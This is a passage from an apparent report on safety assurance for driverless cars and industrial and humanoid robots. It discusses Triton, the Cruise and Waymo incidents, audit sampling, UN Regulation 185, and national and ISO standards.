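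| Nobody can change the scanner's settings without permission | Position of the key switch and the stored trigger distance | The key is turned without a work order |

The first indicator would probably cross its threshold on the first day, because people usually walk at about 1.4 metres a second. At that speed, the scanner would have to trigger at about 3 metres, but the maker set it to 2.5 metres. If the detector missed someone walking at that speed, the robot could still be moving at about half a metre a second when they collided. The maker would learn this from a day of routine measurements instead of an injury, and could lengthen the trigger distance or lower the top speed.

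Indicators cover only assumptions that somebody wrote down, and an intruder who controls the robot may be able to falsify its records. A second source, such as a fixed camera in the aisle, helps. Several of the investigations below depended on records the operator didn't control.

### Triton

In 2017, intruders loaded malware, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the ones that ran the plant and were there to shut it down if, for example, a pressure went too high. In 2022, the US Justice Department published an indictment against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The indictment alleges that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, but no court has tested this allegation.

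The malware instead caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the plant down twice. FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, reported that each controller had several processors that checked one another's program. When the check failed, the controller went to its safe state. This protection against accidental faults exposed the attack by luck, since the malware's programmer might have avoided the fault with more care.

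The plant's operators wrongly assumed that an intruder in the network could not reprogram the safety controllers, which were the last line of protection. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent changes during normal running, but somebody had left it in the programming position. Testing whether the safety program could be changed from the engineering computer would have exposed this, as would an alarm on the key switch. The robot's maker needs to guard against the same weakness, since a key also protects the scanner's settings.

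The plant also missed a chance to find the intruders after the first shutdown, in June. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, later said that investigators had attributed that shutdown to a mechanical fault. The intruders kept their access until the second shutdown in August. Engineers looking for a broken part had no particular reason to check the controller's memory for someone else's program. When a safety device trips without explanation, it would be sensible to compare its software with the approved copy before restarting it.

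### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her before stopping. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at less than 8 miles an hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had lost track of where the woman was. Pulling out of traffic is reasonable after a minor side impact. The safety argument would have relied on this fallback to reduce risk after a collision, but here it was safer for the car to stay still.

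Driving more miles before release would probably not have exposed the problem. When Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about 5 million driverless miles, so at those rates it had a 5% to 39% chance of having even one such collision. A hazard analysis could have found the problem much sooner. The team would have asked what happens if the car gives the command to pull over when it shouldn't, and there is a fair chance that someone would have thought of a person under the car. Engineers could then have tested that case on a track with a dummy, or by deleting the pedestrian from the detector's output just after a simulated impact.

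Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said the company had not shown officials the later part of the video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired, found that employees had played or tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not told officials about the dragging. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later, Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

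An assessor who relies on an operator's incident reports also relies on the claim that they are complete. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, the original sensor recording, preserved automatically and supplied with the written report, would have been much better evidence than a meeting. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues name the dragging as one of two crashes that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down a driverless programme. In the other, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in 2018.

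### Waymo and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus puts out its stop arm and flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car steering around a bus that was displaying these signals while children were getting off. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop arm were not visible from the car. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

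The school district in Austin then reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update, which it had installed the month before. The district reported more violations after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, a car in Austin stopped for a bus that month and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

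Three claims turned out to be false or doubtful: that the car stops for school buses, that the first update fixed the problem, and that a person would catch what the software missed. The person in the third claim is a remote assistant, who sees the scene through the same cameras as the software.

Waymo's crash statistics didn't show any of this, because a car that illegally passes a stopped bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the injury count. A company can cut pedestrian injuries by 93% and still break a rule that protects children. Much of the evidence of the violations came from cameras on the buses. The share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally would have been a better indicator, but calculating it requires a count of all the stopped buses the cars encountered, as well as the violations.

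That count also determines how soon anyone can tell whether a remedy works. Suppose Waymo's cars in a city meet 40 stopped buses each school day and used to pass one in 200 illegally (both figures are invented), or one every five school days. By the zero-failure bound, 15 school days without a violation would show only that the new software is probably no worse than the old. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 6,000 buses, or 150 school days, without a violation. It would be better for Waymo to borrow some buses and test the update on a closed site, with the buses at various angles and their lights partly hidden, before using it around children.

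Construction zones have caused problems similar to those with school buses. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated cars, with tests to measure them, and wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. Such tests could cover behaviour that is dangerous but rarely leads to a crash.

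### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped in the streets, some at junctions, and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next day.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut led to so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when the fleet was small.

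The mistake was to treat the requests as independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 assistants each take half a minute per request, so together they handle 40 a minute. On a normal day ten requests arrive each minute, and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After a quarter of an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask waits about seven and a half minutes for an answer. The power cut is a common cause of both the extra requests and the delay in answering them.

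Waymo could have found this out with a drill in which every simulated car asked for help at once. The longest wait for an answer would be a useful indicator, because one bad evening would barely change a yearly average. The power cut also weakens the claim that a stopped car is in a lower-risk state. That is usually true for its passengers, but a row of cars stopped at a junction can delay an ambulance. Waymo's crash statistics would include anyone who drove into a stopped car, but not a patient who waited longer for help. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA called on companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews.

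Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The cars should then send fewer requests to human assistants. That should shorten the queues, but it also means fewer human checks, so Waymo needs new evidence that the cars cross safely without them. It should also consider that somebody could cause the same problem on purpose, for example by cutting the connection between the cars and the assistants.

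### Why years without an attack prove little

A clean record is reasonably good evidence about accidents. If 100 robots each work for ten years without a brake failure, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of about three failures per 1,000 robot-years, as long as the robots and their use stay the same.

The same ten years without a successful attack are much weaker evidence. Because all 100 robots share the same software, the record is closer to ten trials than to 1,000, which gives an upper limit of about one chance in four of a successful attack each year. Even that limit is too optimistic, because it assumes that next year's attackers will resemble those of the past ten years. A published vulnerability, a better AI tool or a quarrel with a former employee could suddenly change the risk.

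Attackers also choose targets where they expect an attack to achieve something. A maker's first 100 robots may have been left alone because nobody thought them worth attacking, but the maker may then sell 10,000 to a firm that has enemies. After the Triton attack, according to the American indictment, the same group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them. Nobody could have foreseen this from those refineries' own records of safe operation.

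A clean record may also omit attacks that nobody recognized. Staff at the Saudi plant mistook an attack in June 2017 for a mechanical fault. A factory that never compares the software on its robots with the approved version can truthfully report that it knows of no attacks, but that is weak evidence that the robots haven't been attacked.

Some service records help with security. If the maker can show how many times intruders tried to break into the maintenance computer last year (say 40), which routes they used, and what stopped them, this is evidence that particular protections work against particular attackers. Records of how long it took to discover each intrusion are also useful. These records only cover attacks that have happened, so attack experiments have to cover those that haven't.

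### The record for industrial and humanoid robots

Factory robots have no public record comparable to Waymo's. The United States has no equivalent of its crash reporting order for these robots, so researchers search general records of workplace accidents. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States* (2023), Larry Layne of the American workplace safety institute NIOSH identified 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017. In most cases, a stationary robot struck a worker, often during maintenance.

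Another study searched the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA, the American workplace regulator, and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 23 involved mobile robots, the type closest to the invented one, and most of the injuries in those 23 were broken legs and feet. Employers have to report only the worst injuries, such as amputations and those that put someone in hospital, so a robot that regularly knocks people over without serious harm may never appear in these reports.

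Neither study can give an accident rate per hour of operation, because nobody collects data on how many hours robots work near people. Twenty-three accidents would be alarming among 1,000 mobile robots but fairly reassuring among 100,000. The reports are also short and rarely identify the software, so they can't show whether a learned component misjudged something or whether anyone had tampered with it.

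The record for humanoid robots is even thinner, consisting largely of videos, company statements and a few legal claims. In November 2025 a former head of product safety at the American company Figure sued the firm, alleging that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The case may eventually make test results public, but neither an allegation in a lawsuit nor a demonstration video is a safety record.

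A maker of factory robots can still collect its own record. At a minimum, it needs the hours each robot worked, the number of people the robot encountered, the software version, and every contact or near miss, reported in the same way at every site. If several makers published these figures, an assessor could begin to compare them. For now, the maker of a new robot must rely almost entirely on evidence from before release, and nobody outside the company can check a claim that its type of robot has a good safety record.

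## What approval authorities and auditors require

Most of the evidence in the robot's safety case comes from its maker, who wants to sell it. In an audit, someone who did not build the robot checks the argument and how the maker works. Auditors can't read everything, so they usually check a sample.

Suppose the maker has 400 update records, and eight of them lack the test results that the maker promised in the safety case. An auditor who picks 20 records at random has a 34% chance of finding at least one of the eight, and would need about 125 records to raise that chance to 95%. She could do better by asking for the records of 20 of the 30 urgent security patches, because people in a hurry tend to skip tests. If all eight bad records are among those 30, she is practically certain to find one. The auditor learns much less if the maker chooses the sample.

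She should also trace the records in both directions. She can start from the claim about the scanner, ask for the braking tests and check that they still apply to the current software. She can then pick a robot on the factory floor, read its trigger distance and ask for the matching record, which could reveal a robot missing from the maker's list.

An auditor's signature gives little assurance if the auditor hasn't checked the evidence. QinetiQ was the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser on the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in 2006. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports.

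Even a careful certificate is evidence only about what somebody examined. The safety controllers in the Triton attack belonged to a product line certified to the second-highest of the four safety levels in IEC 61508. Even if the certificate is correct about how rarely the hardware fails, an assessor could not learn from it that somebody at the plant had left the key in the programming position.

### The legal position of Regulation 185

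In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted on two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada.

Regulation 185 is still a draft because more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement can block it by objecting within six months of the United Nations notice of 30 July 2026. If they don't, it counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. It won't bind parties that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it from that date. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which doesn't fit this procedure. The secretary of the responsible working party gave January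 2027 as the expected date in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The global technical regulation, by contrast, doesn't bind makers directly. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, established it by consensus on 24 June, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of UN vehicle documents. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start a national process for incorporating some or all of it, and to give written reasons if it decides it can't.

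According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the people who led the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on the maker's management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits learned software, because a maker could train a car to pass a short list of published tests. But it also makes a certificate's reliability depend on the judgement of the authority that issued it. When Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also apply to countries that receive an approved car, Britain replied that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. The other countries therefore depend on that authority having enough skilled staff.

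### What a car maker has to show

The safety management system is the set of responsibilities and procedures the company uses to control risk, from design to the end of the vehicle's life. Under guidance proposed for the new rules, the authority would check that the company's safety policy sets out its principles, recognises the risks, describes who is responsible, gives evidence of commitment and explains how the company involves its staff.

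The guidance shows how easily an audit can shift from checking practice to checking paperwork. One proposal in the GlobalAutoRegs catalogue would delete a sentence saying that companies should actively develop competence through structured training. Auditors would instead check whether the company has training plans and maintains them. Plans are easier to check, but a company with excellent plans can still let an untrained engineer approve a release. An auditor could pick three recent releases and ask the people who approved them what result would have made them refuse.

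The safety case describes the system, explains the safety concept, and sets out claims, arguments and evidence. The maker also needs an independent review of the safety case. The central requirement is that the car be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The proposed guidance treats this as a general concept, lets each maker explain how it applies the comparison, and does not presume that any method is better than another.

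The choice of human benchmark can decide the result. Suppose a driverless car has 2.5 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco. That is 63% below the human benchmark of 6.71 that Waymo uses there, but 32% above the rate of about 1.9 for the wider urban area, which is based on the insurers' institute's figure with the same correction for unreported crashes. A maker could defend either comparison, so the authority has to ask where the cars will drive and which human drivers they will replace.

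### Three forms of testing and one measure of coverage

The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The authority assesses whether the simulator is credible and whether the three sources together cover enough of the operational design domain (ODD). Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs, which require the maker to describe how it finds and selects scenarios for normal driving, for situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and for system failures. The maker must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", including conditions at the edges of the domain.

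Mileage alone won't be enough under the rules, but driving on real roads is one of the three required forms of testing. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, also writes that "miles driven is not evidence", a stronger claim than the paragraphs it quotes support.

The quoted paragraphs leave the coverage target to the maker, and the authority decides whether it is reasonable. A high combined figure can hide heavy reliance on one form of testing. Suppose a maker divides the domain into 1,000 combinations of road, weather and traffic. Simulation covers 950 of them, and track and road tests together cover 320. If 960 combinations appear in at least one form of testing, combined coverage is 96%, but 640 of those combinations are tested only in simulation. An error in how the simulator models rain could affect most of that evidence. The authority should therefore ask for the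 coverage of each form of testing as well as the total, and for an explanation of why simulation is good enough where it is the only evidence.

Definitions also determine what a maker has to test. In May 2026 Sentient Futures asked the drafters to include animals among "other road users". Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group put off the decision. The draft already lists animal behaviour in an annex, so even without the change, a maker that ignored deer would have trouble defending its scenarios.

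### Reports, attacks and retraining after approval

The maker's duties continue after approval. The car must record safety-relevant data, and the maker must promptly notify the authority of critical events, send short-term reports on these and other significant events, and report periodically on wider trends.

The rules also require cybersecurity and software update capabilities, as Inside Global Tech notes, alongside the separate approvals under Regulations 155 and 156. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to change the guidance on reporting attacks, replacing "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" (an ECU is one of the car's control computers) with any cybersecurity threat identified to such a computer. Makers would then report threats before an intruder succeeds, which is useful because another maker may have the same weakness. But the authority could receive so many reports that it misses the serious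 ones.

The European Commission also proposes that makers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Such a plan would have been useful to Waymo when the San Francisco power cut stopped many of its cars at once, and would be equally useful after an attack on a shared update server.

The UN groups haven't settled how to handle changes to learned components. Under one document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining creates a new version that needs fresh validation, verification and assessment. In October the Netherlands presented a different idea, an audited "AI management system", under which not every model update would need reapproval (presentation listed in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

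The Dutch idea would save a lot of work on small updates, but version 4.2 of the robot's detector is a reason for caution. It missed fewer people in total but more of those who were walking or standing. An auditor of the process could confirm that the maker had compared the two versions but might not notice that it had compared only the totals. The authority could reasonably let a maker retrain within agreed limits, as the American medical regulator does, if those limits apply separately to each group of people.

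Japan has raised a further difficulty with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Investigators may be unable to tell why such a car acted as it did or to reproduce the error. So far, Japan has proposed identifying the issues before considering amendments.

Britain has found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. Two authorities could therefore check different things and issue the same certificate. The guidance should help, but the forum may not adopt it until March 2027, about two months after the Regulation is due to take effect. The May draft was also not meant to add obligations. The motoring federation FIA seems right to call the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving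 Systems Adopted*.

### Objections from carmakers and consumers

The American car industry and a leading American consumer organisation both criticised the human-driver benchmark in the January draft of the global technical regulation. Consumer Reports (2026) called the comparison insufficient without objective criteria that a maker and a regulator could both apply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, wants measurable criteria based on scenarios. Until those exist, it would rely on the principle that a car must be free of unreasonable risk, which fits American law better than the human-driver benchmark but is no easier to measure.

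The Alliance supported adopting the rules despite a long list of objections. Several concern requirements that no maker could be sure of meeting. For example, the draft says that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions", which the Alliance considers unachievable because sensors can be blocked and cars need room to stop. It also objects that makers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many are enough, which could make testing endless. These are good reasons to write clearer guidance but weaker reasons to drop the requirements, since a maker could easily test a fixed number of scenarios and still choose the wrong ones.

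The two organisations disagree most about who should check a safety case. Consumer Reports fears that without independent evaluation, safety cases will become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance points out that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and that NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the staff to approve a safety case before sale. It would prefer document inspections and oversight after release. It adds that no country can yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft calls for, and that the draft sets no deadline for a decision and no appeals procedure.

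The industry has an interest in lighter checks, but its point about capacity is plausible, and a rushed assessment would give the public false confidence. But relying mainly on checks after release has a serious drawback. After the Cruise collision in San Francisco, the authorities could suspend permits and impose fines, but a woman had already been injured. An outside reviewer with a few weeks and full access to the evidence couldn't have checked everything, but might have anticipated such an accident.

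The Alliance would let a reviewer work for the maker, as long as they are organisationally separate from the development team. An internal reviewer knows the product and can see confidential data, while an outsider has less to lose by refusing to sign. It would be sensible to use both, with the outsider concentrating on the few claims that could lead to a death if they were wrong.

Another objection concerns lawsuits. American claimants can demand a company's internal documents, and the Alliance wants to stop courts from treating internal safety analyses as admissions. Without some protection, a maker's lawyers might discourage engineers from recording doubts that an honest safety case should include. But blanket secrecy would hide evidence from injured people, so any protection should cover recording a doubt but not deciding to ignore it.

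Consumer Reports, like the insurers' researchers, wants companies to report their mileage. The Alliance is more worried about having to report trivial events. Its example is somebody buying a bandage at a pharmacy, which might count as medical attention. Companies could report mileage without reporting such minor events.

For now, none of this creates a federal duty in the United States. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases, management systems and remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

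### China, California and Britain

China published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers cars, buses and lorries, and applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions. Different laboratories can apply detailed requirements more consistently, but makers can also tune a car to them more easily. A separate mandatory standard, GB 44495, covers cybersecurity, so a reviewer has to read two files to see how an attack would affect a safety claim.

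California completed new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. Earlier drafts required a safety case and a minimum test distance for each stage of permission, 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Even if cars drove 50,000 miles without an injury crash, their true rate could still be as high as about 60 injury crashes per million miles, roughly nine times Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco. Testing over that distance can reveal a very unsafe system, but nearly all the evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver has to come from the safety case. Since July, a separate state law has allowed police to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices could reveal problems such as cars illegally passing school buses.

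In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft has no separate principle for cyber resilience, probably because vehicle approval already covers cybersecurity under Regulation 155.

Avoiding duplication is reasonable, but the comparison with human drivers works badly for attacks. Someone who steals one signing key could make every automated vehicle in a city brake at once. Human drivers can't be attacked this way, so there is no human rate to compare with. Even a short principle that attacks must not invalidate the safety claims would oblige the maker to connect its security evidence to the rest of the case. The Act is stronger on honesty, because it makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety-relevant information or give false information,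 with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result.

### Machines in the factory

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, and it adds cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. But it covers robots with an arm, and the invented robot only carries loads. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, is the closer match. If the maker later mounts an arm on the robot, both standards become relevant.

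ISO 3691-4 requires the function that detects people to reach "performance level d", which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. In the attack-fault tree for the robot's emergency stop, accidental failures, not counting attacks, added up to exactly one per million hours, so the function just misses the level. The maker would need slightly better brake controls.

The camera detector misses somebody about once in 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the limit. A miss by working software is different from a hardware failure, but either can leave a person unprotected. The maker therefore has a strong reason to adopt the 3-metre trigger distance, so that people's safety depends on the scanner alone and the detector only makes the robot's movements smoother.

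That choice may also change who has to approve the robot. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, most makers assess their own machines, keep a technical file for inspectors and apply the CE mark. An outside organisation, called a notified body, has to take part when a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. It is debatable whether a detector whose training ends before delivery counts as self-evolving, but this matters only if the detector performs a safety function.

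The regulation requires makers to protect safety-related software and settings from accidental or intentional corruption, and to build control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The machine must also keep evidence of interventions in its software. The robot's maker could use its attack reports and update records to show that the robot meets these requirements, but in a self-assessment nobody outside the company checks these documents before sale.

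Certification under IEC 62443 can add an outside check on security. Certification bodies can assess how a supplier develops its products against one part of the series, or what a component can do, such as giving each user a separate password, against another. The standard distinguishes the security level a component is capable of from the level an installation achieves. A certified maintenance computer is still easy to break into if the factory gives everyone the same password, so the safety case needs evidence about the installation in addition to any certificate.

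UL 4600, the American standard that calls for safety performance indicators, mainly covers vehicles. It also requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and has long lists of points for the safety case's writers to consider. An item about somebody moving a sensor could have led them to notice the tilted scanner. The standard sets no acceptable crash rate. It requires a security plan but leaves most of the plan's content to other documents. Conformity is therefore good evidence that the maker considered many questions, but weaker evidence that it answered them correctly.

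| Route | What the maker prepares | Who judges it | How security enters | What change reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Management system documents, safety case, test results | National authority or its technical service | Required capabilities, plus Regulation 155 | A change to the approved type; treatment of retraining still under discussion |
| US federal rules | No safety case before sale; crash reports afterwards | The maker, then NHTSA if a defect appears | Mostly voluntary guidance | None, but a defect can lead to a recall |
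| China | Evidence against GB 44721 | The industry ministry, with test laboratories | Separate standard, GB 44495 | New or updated automated driving functions |
| California | Permit application and safety case | Department of Motor Vehicles | The maker certifies that the car can detect and respond to attacks | A wider ODD, such as new roads or higher speeds |
| Britain | Application for authorisation | The transport secretary | Vehicle approval | Doubt that the car still meets the self-driving test |
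| EU Machinery Regulation | Technical file with a risk assessment | The maker, or a notified body for some learned safety functions | Legal duty to protect safety software | A substantial modification that the maker had not planned |
| IEC 62443 certification | Product and development records | Certification body | The whole subject | A change to the certified version, under the scheme's rules |
| UL 4600 | Safety case | Independent assessor | Security plan | A change that affects a claim |

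The differences in the last column can matter most. The robot's maker planned from the start to retrain its detector, so version 4.2 might not count as a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation. The maker would still be responsible for the robot's safety, but it could release the new version without showing any outsider how it compares with the old one. A factory that buys the robots can guard against this by requiring in its contract the results for each group of people before it accepts an update.

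### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot needs power to keep its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone. This conflicts with the usual safety rules for machines, which are based on the assumption that stopping a machine makes it safer. If a rigid humanoid 1.7 metres tall toppled over, pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. Anyone within 1.7 metres could be hit, even if the robot had been standing still.

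ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, on legs or wheels. Until it is finished, a certificate under an existing standard may cover a humanoid's arms, battery or emergency stop button but not the risk of it falling. A buyer should ask which standard the assessor applied and whether they tested the emergency stop while the robot was walking and carrying a load.

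One solution is for the robot to kneel before it cuts the power. Kneeling takes time and depends on working motors and control software, which an intruder may have altered. An independent timer can still cut the power, but the robot may then fall. The maker would have to test kneeling from many positions, with a failed joint and after tampering. For a humanoid in a factory today, a fence is easier to assess, if it stands further away than the robot could reach after stumbling and falling.
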